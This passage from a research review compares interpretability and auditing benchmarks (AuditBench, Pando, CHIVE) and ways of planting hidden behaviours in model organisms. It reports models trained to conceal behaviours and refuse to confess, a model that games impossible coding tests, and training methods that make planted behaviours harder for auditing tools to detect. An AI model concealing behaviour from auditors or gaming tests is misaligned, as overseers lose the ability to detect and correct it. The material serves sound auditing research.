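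Matryoshka attribution's good recall is evidence that its lead doesn't come only from training on CPR. But its recall depended on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the scores, and fell to chance with a common default setting. Arora and colleagues explain that this setting largely ignores the size of each gradient, which removes information about which neurons matter most.

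The known neurons are also an imperfect ground truth. They come from one layer, so a method that correctly ranks neurons from other layers first would have lower recall.

### The average layer or the best layer

The summary of a score can reverse a ranking even when the score itself stays the same. For MIB's causal-variable track, the published table gives both the average over layers and the result in the best layer. These are the percentages for the answer to easy ARC questions in Gemma-2:

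| Method | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 88 | 94 |
| Learned mask on original dimensions | 82 | 99 |
| Whole activation vector | 63 | 100 |

DAS learns new directions in activation space, chosen so that overwriting them has the effect the proposed algorithm predicts. DAS and the learned mask both train on the faithfulness score that evaluators later use on other data, so resemblance to the score can't easily explain why the two swap ranks. It may help explain why DAS usually beats methods whose features were fixed in advance. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods that learn features without being told which quantity to find.

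The whole-vector method involves no learning. The evaluators overwrite the entire activation vector at one position in one layer. If that position already holds the chosen answer in that layer, this transfers the answer along with everything else, so the method gets a perfect score in its best layer without isolating the answer. It does much worse when the target is the answer's position in the list of options, because overwriting the whole vector can also transfer the answer itself. On that target, it scores 74 in its best layer, against 88 for DAS.

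The best layer's score is more useful to someone who wants one place to intervene, but chance variation can inflate it because it is the highest of many scores. The average across layers is better for comparing how well methods isolate a quantity throughout the network, although it includes layers where the quantity may not be present.

DAS and the learned mask usually rank in the same order whether scores are averaged across layers or taken from the best layer. DAS has the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons that use this percentage score. In three of those 17, the learned mask scores higher in the best layer, by five, two and one points. All three concern the answer to a multiple-choice question, the quantity for which the whole vector also does well.

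### Insertion, deletion and known causes

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared common metrics for input attribution with known causes in a network with hand-set weights. The network receives an image with patches of four colours on a dark grey background, counts the pixels of each colour and outputs the most common of the four. Pixels of that colour are evidence for the answer, pixels of the other three are evidence against it, and the background has no effect.

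An added feature imitates how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. If any pixel has a colour outside the expected set, extra channels become active and disturb the count unpredictably. This never happens on the original images, but it does when a test paints pixels black.

They then ranked eight attribution methods in four ways. The first uses F1 to compare each method's map with the pixels of the winning colour. Insertion starts from a black image and restores the pixels a method marks as important. With a good method, the right answer's probability should rise quickly. Deletion is pixel flipping that blackens the most important pixels first. Sensitivity-N blackens random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output follows the sum of their attributed values.

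| Method | Known causes | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Information bottleneck | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Guided Backprop | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extremal perturbation | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GradCAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Integrated gradients ranks next to last when methods are scored against the known causes, but first on both insertion and deletion. Zhang and colleagues report that insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N have Spearman correlations of 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 with the known-cause ranking. The ranks in their table give lower correlations, about −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 respectively. Insertion agrees least with the known-cause ranking in both sets of figures.

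Much of the success of integrated gradients probably comes from treating black as blank, as the insertion and deletion tests do. The method's default blank image is black. Black disturbs this network, so turning a grey background pixel black changes the output. Integrated gradients therefore gives values to background pixels, and those pixels count as important in the tests because they are turned black there, even though they don't affect the network's output on the original image.

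The paper's list of settings gives the blank as the true background colour, but its discussion of the results gives it as black. Black is more consistent with the poor score against the known causes. In a separate comparison, integrated gradients failed to reach an F1 of 0.5 with a black blank but reached it with the true background colour.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the extra channels, which did not change the network's behaviour on any original image. The reported correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. So the agreement between these metrics and the known causes depends partly on how a network reacts to images it would never normally receive. A developer could in principle change a method's insertion score by changing only those reactions.

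The metrics agreed almost perfectly with the known causes in a simpler setup, where another hand-built network counted white pixels on a black background and output the remainder after division by a fixed number. The rank correlations over eleven entries, including random and constant maps, were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. Black was the true background here, so blackening a pixel caused no disturbance. But the agreement is less impressive because Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the metrics to this task. Their version credits a method whenever changing one more pixel changes the output. This effectively counts the white pixels the method has found, which is nearly the same as comparing its map with the known causes.

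### Assumptions in the answer key

A score based on known causes also depends on assumptions. DeepSHAP usually finds the relevant pixels in the four-colour images but often confuses those that support an answer with those that oppose it. It reaches an F1 of 0.5 if the evaluators ignore the sign of its values, but fails if they score supporting and opposing pixels separately. That failure matters if the user needs to know the direction of an effect.

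LIME, which ranks first when methods are scored against the known causes, assigns one value to each region of an image, and a separate segmentation algorithm determines the regions. Its F1 score reached 0.6 with one algorithm, reached 0.5 but not 0.6 with another, and did not reach 0.5 with a third. The benchmark's causes lie in compact patches, which should suit a method that groups neighbouring pixels. LIME might do worse if the causes were single pixels scattered over the image.

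Zhang and colleagues sometimes adjusted the ground truth to suit the methods. GradCAM and two others produce smooth, coarse maps, so in a separate test the team compared those maps with a smoothed version of the true pixels. All three methods then passed the 0.5 threshold for supporting pixels. This adjustment is fair for testing whether a method points to roughly the right area, but the result can't be compared directly with a score that requires exact pixels.

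### Retraining the network

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing networks on unfamiliar images. ROAR removes a share of each image's pixels, starting with those an attribution method ranks as most important, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. Because the new network has trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity should no longer lower its accuracy.

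The drawback is that the test no longer examines the network the method was explaining. A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why this can matter, although they used it to make a different point. They trained a network on two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when given only the edge shapes, but when given only the centre shapes it got one of the two right, no better than guessing.

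A correct attribution for this network would mark the edge shapes. If ROAR removed them, a new network could learn to classify both images perfectly from the centre shapes, so the correct attribution would get no credit. A method that marked the centre shapes would get the same result, because the new network could use the edges. Accuracy would fall only for a method that marked both, even though the original network ignored the centre shapes. When images contain several clues that are each enough to classify them, ROAR therefore favours methods that find everything informative in the data, whether or not the original network used it.

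## Do tools that reveal planted behaviours also help with natural ones?

A benchmark can measure how much a tool helps an investigator, usually a language model, work out how another model behaves, rather than score explanations. The tool's score is its uplift, the difference between how well the investigator does with it and without it. No method can copy the formula for this score the way some copy the formula for faithfulness. But the score depends on which behaviours the benchmark includes, what each tool is allowed to access, and how much the investigator can learn without the tool.

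The benchmarks *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) and *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known behaviour. A third benchmark, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), uses an automated pipeline called CHIVE to collect unexpected behaviours of ordinary models.

| | AuditBench | Pando | CHIVE |
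|---|---|---|---|
| Includes | 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models | Random decision rules in 720 models | Odd behaviour that nobody planted |
| Question for the investigator | What is the hidden behaviour? | What will the model decide on new inputs? | Would this edit to the prompt change the behaviour? |
| Inputs behind each tool's output | Differ between tools | The same ten for every tool | The same transcript for every tool |
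| Baseline | Free conversation with the model | Ten inputs with the model's answers | Reading the transcript |

### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Some of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others need a trigger, as with one model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

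Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. After this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. A benchmark of such models would mostly reward asking them directly. The team therefore trained them not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gives the model evasive answers to imitate, or KTO, which also penalises confessions. These combinations give four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

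The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the test model, and the team adds one tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language-model judge finds the hidden behaviour among them. It gets 16 attempts for each combination of tool and model.

White-box tools use the model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. Three of AuditBench's five white-box tools are an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two steer the model's activations while it answers. The most successful black-box tools are "scaffolded", meaning that a helper model uses a hint from the investigator to write up to 100 new prompts per call and returns all the answers.

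With chat alone, the investigator succeeds in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, has the model continue raw text outside the chat format and raises success to 58.0%. The two other scaffolded tools reach 53.2% and 51.6%. The white-box tools' average depends on how the test models were trained:

| How the test models were trained | White-box tools compared with chat alone (percentage points) |
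|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | +6.7 |
| Conversations, then SFT | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents, then KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations, then KTO | −3.8 |

These figures reflect the team's correction of an error in the KTO training data. Each group contains 14 models, so the average difference over the whole benchmark is within half a point of zero. White-box tools would have looked useful on a benchmark limited to the first group and harmful on one limited to KTO models.

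The winning tool's lead also depends on the mix of models. Scaffolded text completion succeeds in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool beats chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

The best tool also varies with the behaviour. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, and chat alone revealed this in only 1 of 16 runs. The investigator found it in 8 runs with the SAE, whose active features included several about AI governance, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But no white-box tool helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic. A scaffolded tool that has the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

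The regulation example is weaker evidence than it looks, because its model was one of the 12, out of 56, on which Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools. All 12 were trained with SFT. The tuning included choosing how strictly to filter the SAE's features. This may have helped the white-box tools on SFT models, where they do best, although using a single threshold for all 12 models leaves little room for overfitting.

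The scores also reflect the investigator's skill. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the listed test cases. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

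### Pando and the model's own explanations

If a model describes its behaviour accurately when asked, an investigator hardly needs a white-box tool. Zhong and colleagues therefore controlled what the model says about itself. They trained copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. Each copy follows a random decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A simple tree might answer yes to every used car and no to every new one.

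Some copies also learned to give their true reasons, some learned to give false reasons based on fields their rule ignores, and some learned only to answer. There are 720 models, 20 for each combination of three topics, four rule sizes and three kinds of explanation. The team kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation cases.

For every method, GPT-5.1 receives the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of the tool being tested, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the percentage of the model's decisions that the rule predicts correctly. In prefilling, a black-box method, the team starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model finish it. RelP, the best white-box method, is a modified form of gradient attribution.

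| Added to the ten examples | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Prefilling beats RelP by 2.4 points when explanations are true and loses by 5.6 when they are false. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way, so RelP's 5.6-point lead is much more certain than prefilling's 2.4-point lead. The logit lens and SAE features stay within about a point of the baseline in all three settings.

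The size of RelP's advantage depends on the baseline. Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and combines the predictions of the rest by vote. Without using the model's internals, it scores 76.3, 77.1 and 78.5 in the three settings. When explanations are false, RelP leads this program by only 0.2 points, but it leads the language model that sees the same examples by 3.7. The program has an unrealistic advantage because it is built with the information that the rule is a decision tree. Still, its score suggests that better analysis of the same ten examples could provide part of RelP's benefit.

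With only three examples, RelP leads the language-model baseline by about ten points when explanations are absent or false, and the gap narrows as examples are added.

### What the tools pick up

To find out why most white-box methods failed, Zhong and colleagues looked at 80 of the car models that gave no explanations. They turned each method's output into an importance score for each of five fields. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field was scored, the field's value, and whether the model's rule used the field.

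| Method | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, most active | 10% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens tends to give a field a similar score in every model, whether or not the model's rule uses that field. An investigator could learn from this that the prompt is about cars, but not which facts about the car affect the decision. The SAE result is harder to interpret because the team scored each field by the features whose labels mention it. A feature that affected the decision but had a vague label would not count towards the field's score.

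Pando's design may favour gradients. Each field corresponds to particular words in the input, so adding up the gradients over those words gives the field's importance directly. In a real audit, the cause might be spread over a long text or not appear in it at all. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because they came from the original Gemma and the team did not adapt them to the retrained copies. Adapting them would have been expensive, and it might also have given the SAE methods information from additional examples. (Mixing general text into the models' training did not help these tools much.)

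Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to handle real audits. This may not hold for SAEs, because a rule that is simple for people may be hard to detect with a dictionary of features learned before the rule existed. SAEs should be better suited to natural behaviours in unmodified models.

### How CHIVE finds natural behaviours

CHIVE, published in August 2026, tests natural behaviours. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave 9 as the highest possible result.

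The pipeline first sampled 30 answers to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then rated how unexpected the behaviour in the answers was, from 1 to 5. A case went forward if it scored at least 3 and the behaviour appeared in at least 30% of the answers.

An agent then usually ran 10 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and sampling 30 new answers. When it renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the number of answers with the error fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. When it removed the surrounding program, the error persisted. Finally, a judge rated how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the evaluation set kept cases that scored at least 8 out of 10.

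Karvonen and colleagues use the experimental results, rather than the explanation, as ground truth. They turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth testing.

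Three more filters remove claims whose cause is vague, whose effect doesn't reappear when the agent repeats the edit, or whose edit changes several things at once. These filters and the balancing of true and false claims reduce Gemma's set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main result stayed the same when the team tested every tool on the unfiltered set.

### No gain from reading activations

The investigator in CHIVE reads a transcript and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested an SAE, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation. They chose these tools because each had helped investigators in earlier audits. The scores are AUROC, on Gemma's claims:

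| The investigator has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improves on the transcript for any investigator, and two tools make Gemini considerably worse. For Opus, the team also varied the number of calls and the amount of output per call. The differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, the other model they tested the tools on.

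The tools did change individual predictions. In one case, Gemma filled in the Twitch channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

The autoencoder generally made Opus more likely to predict no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. By the tie formula, the autoencoder would have improved overall accuracy if fewer than about 41% of the claims had been true, but 53% were. Even that improvement would not have shown that the autoencoder was informative, because an investigator who simply said "no" more often would also benefit from a lower share of true claims. AUROC largely avoids this problem, because a general shift towards "no" does not change the order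 of the predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually mention both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connect them. The autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). They hinted at the link more often for true claims than for false ones (47% against 30%), but adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001.

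This may explain why the same tools help with planted behaviours. A model trained to conceal a secret word can represent that word in its activations even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator only has to notice something out of place. In the `randomNum` case, nothing is out of place because the misleading names are already in the prompt, and the investigator has to work out whether they matter.

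### Is it the behaviour or the question?

The activation oracle is the clearest example of a tool that helps with planted behaviours but not natural ones. In AuditBench, it beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in models trained on documents with SFT, but it added nothing in CHIVE. SAEs don't show this contrast because they gave little benefit on any group of AuditBench models, despite the regulation example.

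Even for the oracle, AuditBench and CHIVE differ in more than the origin of the behaviour. AuditBench's investigator has to think of the right hypothesis, whereas CHIVE's receives one and has to judge it. A tool could be good for generating hypotheses but poor for testing them. Running CHIVE's experiments on AuditBench's models would help separate the two explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools' main value is in suggesting ideas. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and someone auditing a model for hidden behaviours may have no odd behaviour to describe.

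Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools might do better in system cards. Most behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes. System cards examine more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, and the model may represent these more distinctly. System cards also often include claims about what a model believed, such as that it knew it was concealing misbehaviour. Finally, investigators can focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific.

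These are reasonable conjectures, but CHIVE doesn't test them. Claims about a model's beliefs often imply causal claims. For example, saying that a model thought an action was permitted is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained from it. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that these tools provide only suggestive evidence for causal claims. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what an investigator could have learned from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

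### Equal inputs or each tool at its best?

Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench doesn't limit the number of black-box queries. In one call, a scaffolded tool can return 100 answers to prompts based on the investigator's suspicions. The output from the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle always comes from the same 50 general prompts.

AuditBench's results show how much scaffolding can matter. Without it, the three prompting tools score 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. With it, they score 51.6% to 58.0%, despite having the same kind of access to the model. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Nobody gave the activation oracle a helper that wrote 100 targeted prompts, so AuditBench can't show how well the oracle would have done with similar support.

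On the other hand, a real auditor with access to a model has no reason to stop at ten random inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that turning access into a useful tool takes a lot of work, and that a tool's packaging matters as much as the access it gives. AuditBench's comparison is therefore more relevant to someone choosing between finished tools. Giving each tool the same query budget would be a compromise, but the ranking would then depend on how well each tool's developers used it.

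Giving every method the same inputs favours those that extract a lot from each input. In Pando, these are gradient-based methods, especially when there are few examples. Letting each tool work at its best favours those that improve most with extra prompts and engineering, which in AuditBench is scaffolded prompting.

CHIVE gives every investigator the same transcript, but the team tried hard to get the best out of each tool, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. Poor use of the tools is therefore a less likely explanation for its negative result. However, CHIVE forbids investigators to edit the prompt or intervene on the model's activations, because the right answer is the result of an edit. If each method could work at its best, a black-box investigator would run the edit and be right nearly every time.

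That restriction may also affect RelP, the method that performed best in Pando. Gradients estimate the effect of changing the input, which is close to the kind of experiment CHIVE rules out. Neither CHIVE nor AuditBench tested gradient attribution, so it is unknown whether RelP's advantage extends to natural behaviours.

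## Does the way a test model was trained change which methods succeed?

In AuditBench, white-box tools helped on some groups of models and hurt on others. Every group had the same hidden behaviours, so the difference presumably came from how the models were trained. Anyone building such a benchmark has to choose both which behaviours to plant and how to plant them.

### Ways to plant a behaviour

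Suppose developers want a model that gives bad advice about cakes, such as baking them at 450°F instead of 350°F. They can fine-tune an existing model on example conversations in which an assistant gives this advice, or on synthetic documents, such as invented articles that treat 450°F as normal. A third option is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to make the answer recommending 450°F more likely relative to the one recommending 350°F.

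Developers usually teach a model the behaviour after its ordinary training has finished, with data that is almost all about cakes. They can mix in unrelated text to make this training less narrow. They can also alter a small part of the ordinary training data, so that the model learns the behaviour along with everything else. Another option is distillation, in which a new model (the student) trains on answers from a model that already has the behaviour (the teacher).

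Narrow training may make a behaviour unrealistically easy to find. A model trained only on documents about cakes can reduce its errors by making words about cakes more likely in every context, which could shift its activations even on unrelated text. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues, who compared narrowly trained models with the originals and found that amplifying the average difference in activations was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. If natural behaviours leave no such trace, a benchmark of narrowly trained models will overrate the tools that rely on that trace.

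Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for this trace in Szablewski and colleagues' models. They averaged the activation differences at the start of 10,000 web passages and used Patchscopes to turn the result into words. For the two models trained on cake documents, a language model judged 22.5% and 25.2% of the words relevant to the planted behaviour, including "Ingredient" and "recipe". For the five cake models trained in other ways, the share was at most 0.13%. The higher of the two figures for document-trained models came from the one whose training data also included unrelated text, so mixing in such text didn't remove the trace.

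### The same behaviour in 61 models

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours: false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used conversations, documents and preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Their seventh method was integrated preference training, in which altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the ordinary data. They applied these methods to two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. With some repeats, this gave 61 models, from which they distilled most of another 96. (Some students learned from a model that only had instructions in its prompt.)

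A behaviour is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the team adjusted the training until all versions of a model with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The typical rates on relevant prompts were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. Nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the integrated one, a small difference relative to the submarine rate but a large one relative to the Italian food rate. The OLMo versions for Italian food ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%, and the original model already scored 3%, so one version raised the rate almost twice as much as another, although part of that gap may be sampling error.

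The team tested four tools: activation oracles, steering with the activation difference, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens applies a model's last step to the activations $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, it gives

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the last step uses to score every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Szablewski and colleagues mainly replaced $h_\ell$ with the difference between the trained model's activations and the original's. A language model marked which of the 100 most likely tokens were related to the behaviour, and the score is the total probability of those tokens, averaged over positions in the text. The Jacobian lens adds a correction for how representations change between layers, so it gives the same result as the logit lens at the last layer.

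### Which training methods hide a behaviour best?

With activation oracles and steering, the models from integrated training had roughly the lowest or second-lowest scores for every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens results were similar for submarines, but for Italian food the integrated OLMo model had the highest score of all seven models. This exception is weak evidence because it comes from layer 7, where the scores for Italian food don't rise above the noise floor (which the team estimated by scoring models for behaviours they didn't have). On the last two layers alone, the integrated model would have the second-highest score.

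The order can also change from one layer to the next. These are the logit-lens scores for the OLMo submarine models at the last two layers:

| Training | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 0.003 | 0.687 |
| Conversations and unrelated data | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Preference pairs only | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Preference pairs and unrelated data | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Integrated preference training | 0.012 | 0.034 |

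The model trained only on conversations is the hardest to read at layer 14 and by far the easiest at layer 15. The main results use each model's best layer, so this model counts as the easiest in them.

Mixing unrelated data into the training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, it clearly lowered accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had found that even a small amount of unrelated data reliably hid the behaviour.

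Distillation had a larger effect. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time on their students. Students of teachers trained on preference pairs were the hardest to read, at 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns from answers in its teacher's ordinary style, so it never sees the odd style of the original training data. But distillation alone may not make a model hard to read, because students of the prompted teachers were among the easier ones. Some of those students also showed the behaviour more often on unrelated prompts, which may explain their higher scores.

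To check that these differences weren't accidents of training, the team trained the OLMo cake models three times with the data in different orders. The scores hardly changed, though the tools had little success with the cake models to begin with, which left less room for the scores to vary. Changing the source of the data mattered more. When the team planted the submarine habit with newly generated examples, the models were generally harder to read and the ranking of the training methods changed.

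### Harder models and a different winner

These results show that training changes a tool's score. Benchmark users want to know which tool is best, and the results don't show that training changes that.

Suppose tool X succeeds on 90% of attempts with one model and 50% with another that was trained differently, while tool Y succeeds on 80% and 60%. Both tools do worse on the second model, but the better tool changes from X to Y. Now suppose X scores 90% and 80%, while Y scores 30% and 40%. X does worse on the second model and Y does better, but X wins on both. A difference between tools in which training method is harder is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the ranking of tools to change.

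Szablewski and colleagues can't settle whether training changes which methods succeed, because they score their tools on different scales. They score activation oracles by accuracy, steering by a rating from 1 to 5, and the logit lens and Jacobian lens by a probability. The two lenses also have an advantage, because a judge who knows the planted behaviour marks the relevant tokens, while an investigator using an oracle or steering has to guess the behaviour. AuditBench provides more direct evidence because its investigator had the same task with every tool, and it found that the comparison between white-box tools and plain conversation did change with the training.

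How tools rank could also depend on whether the original model is available. For the submarine model trained only on conversations, the logit-lens score at the last layer falls from 0.687 to about 0.00001 when the lens is applied to the trained model alone. For real models, the original is often unavailable, and a tool that doesn't need it could then rank above the logit lens.

### What the team left out

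Szablewski and colleagues also checked whether an investigator could guess the behaviour from ordinary outputs. It often could for the OLMo models trained on submarine documents, so they left those models out of the main results, along with the Gemma versions and the students of both. These models mentioned submarines in only 1% to 2% of answers to unrelated prompts, but the investigator read 120 answers at a time, so it would see one or two that revealed the behaviour. The team also dropped one student that wrote incoherently, leaving 87 of the 96.

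The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to measure what white-box tools add. But it leaves document training with only two behaviours, while the other training methods have three. Averaging over all behaviours would therefore compare the training methods on different sets of behaviours.

They also left SAEs out of the main comparison for lack of valid signal. On general prompts, the share of relevant features exceeded the noise floor in only one of 12 Gemma models (0.062 against 0.057). The best Italian-food model scored 0.070, but its floor was 0.075. These floors are uncertain because each rests on seven control scores. On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models exceeded the floor. The poor result therefore applies to an auditor who doesn't know which topics to ask about and uses one SAE on small models.

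### What makes a test model acceptable?

Planting a behaviour can damage the rest of a model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from June 2026, argued that researchers need more natural model organisms. In a comment on the note, a developer of some of the models in question called most of the evidence of damage "quite weak".

Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for test models. A test model should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's general abilities, which they measure with MMLU for knowledge and MT-Bench for conversation. Its outputs and activations should also look natural. They check the outputs by having a language model try to distinguish the test model's reasoning on maths problems from the original's, and they check the activations with the Patchscopes test described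 above.

The activation test can put tools that read activation differences at a disadvantage. If benchmark makers reject models whose activation differences reveal the planted behaviour, they remove the cases on which those tools do best. Rejecting these models is fair if natural behaviours leave no such trace, but the test can't establish that.

Wang and colleagues then took 80 of Pando's car models that had learned to answer without explanations and retrained them with DPO instead of SFT, keeping the same decision rules and required accuracy. The new versions kept about 94% of the base model's MT-Bench score, compared with about 86% for the originals. The judge recognised the original versions' reasoning 77% of the time and the new versions' 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

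They also describe a way to limit damage after training. If $W_0$ is the original model's weights and $W_1$ the trained model's, they use

$$W = (1-q)W_0 + qW_1,$$

which keeps a share $q$ of the change. In one model with a planted bias about patients' age, keeping 80% of the change left the bias as strong as before, while keeping 60% or less made it too weak to count.

### General ability and the logit lens

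Wang and colleagues ran seven tools and two baselines on both versions of the 80 Pando models to test whether a tool improved more on the models whose general ability and naturalness had improved more. For the logit lens, changes in the four validation scores together explained 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the size of the rule explained (p = 0.0002). The lens tended to improve more on models with larger gains in MMLU and MT-Bench. A circuit-tracing tool also showed a link, but leaving out a single model could make it disappear. For the other tools, no link remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

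These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that general ability makes a model easier to read. Among the original 80 models, those with better general ability were easier for nearly every tool to read, but they were also easier for an investigator that saw only ten examples of a model's decisions, which can't depend on its MMLU score. This is likely because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to a model's general ability when developers train them in. Once the team controlled for how simple each rule was, the correlations disappeared.

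Comparing two versions of the same model removes much of this problem because both follow the same rule. Some may remain, since complex rules did more damage in the original versions and so left more to repair. However, the investigator with only ten examples showed no link in this comparison, which suggests that the rules don't explain the logit-lens result. The analysis still doesn't show whether the lens overtook any other tool.

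Wang and colleagues found a similar link between general ability and logit-lens scores in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. Scores from the trained model alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.61 with MT-Bench, while scores from the difference between the trained and original models had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.01. The DPO models had both better general ability and higher logit-lens scores than the SFT models, which Wang and colleagues think explains most of the link. The scores were also tiny, and in Szablewski and colleagues' own measurements without the original model, relevant words always received less than 0.1% of the probability.

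The direction of the link between a model's general ability and a tool's success also varies. Wang and colleagues built 163 medical models, each with a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age. Using the Jacobian lens, they found more bias-related words in race models that scored higher on MT-Bench, but fewer in gender and age models that scored higher. A benchmark that admits only models with good general ability could therefore make the same tool look better or worse, depending on the planted behaviour.

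### Seven of 13 AuditBench models

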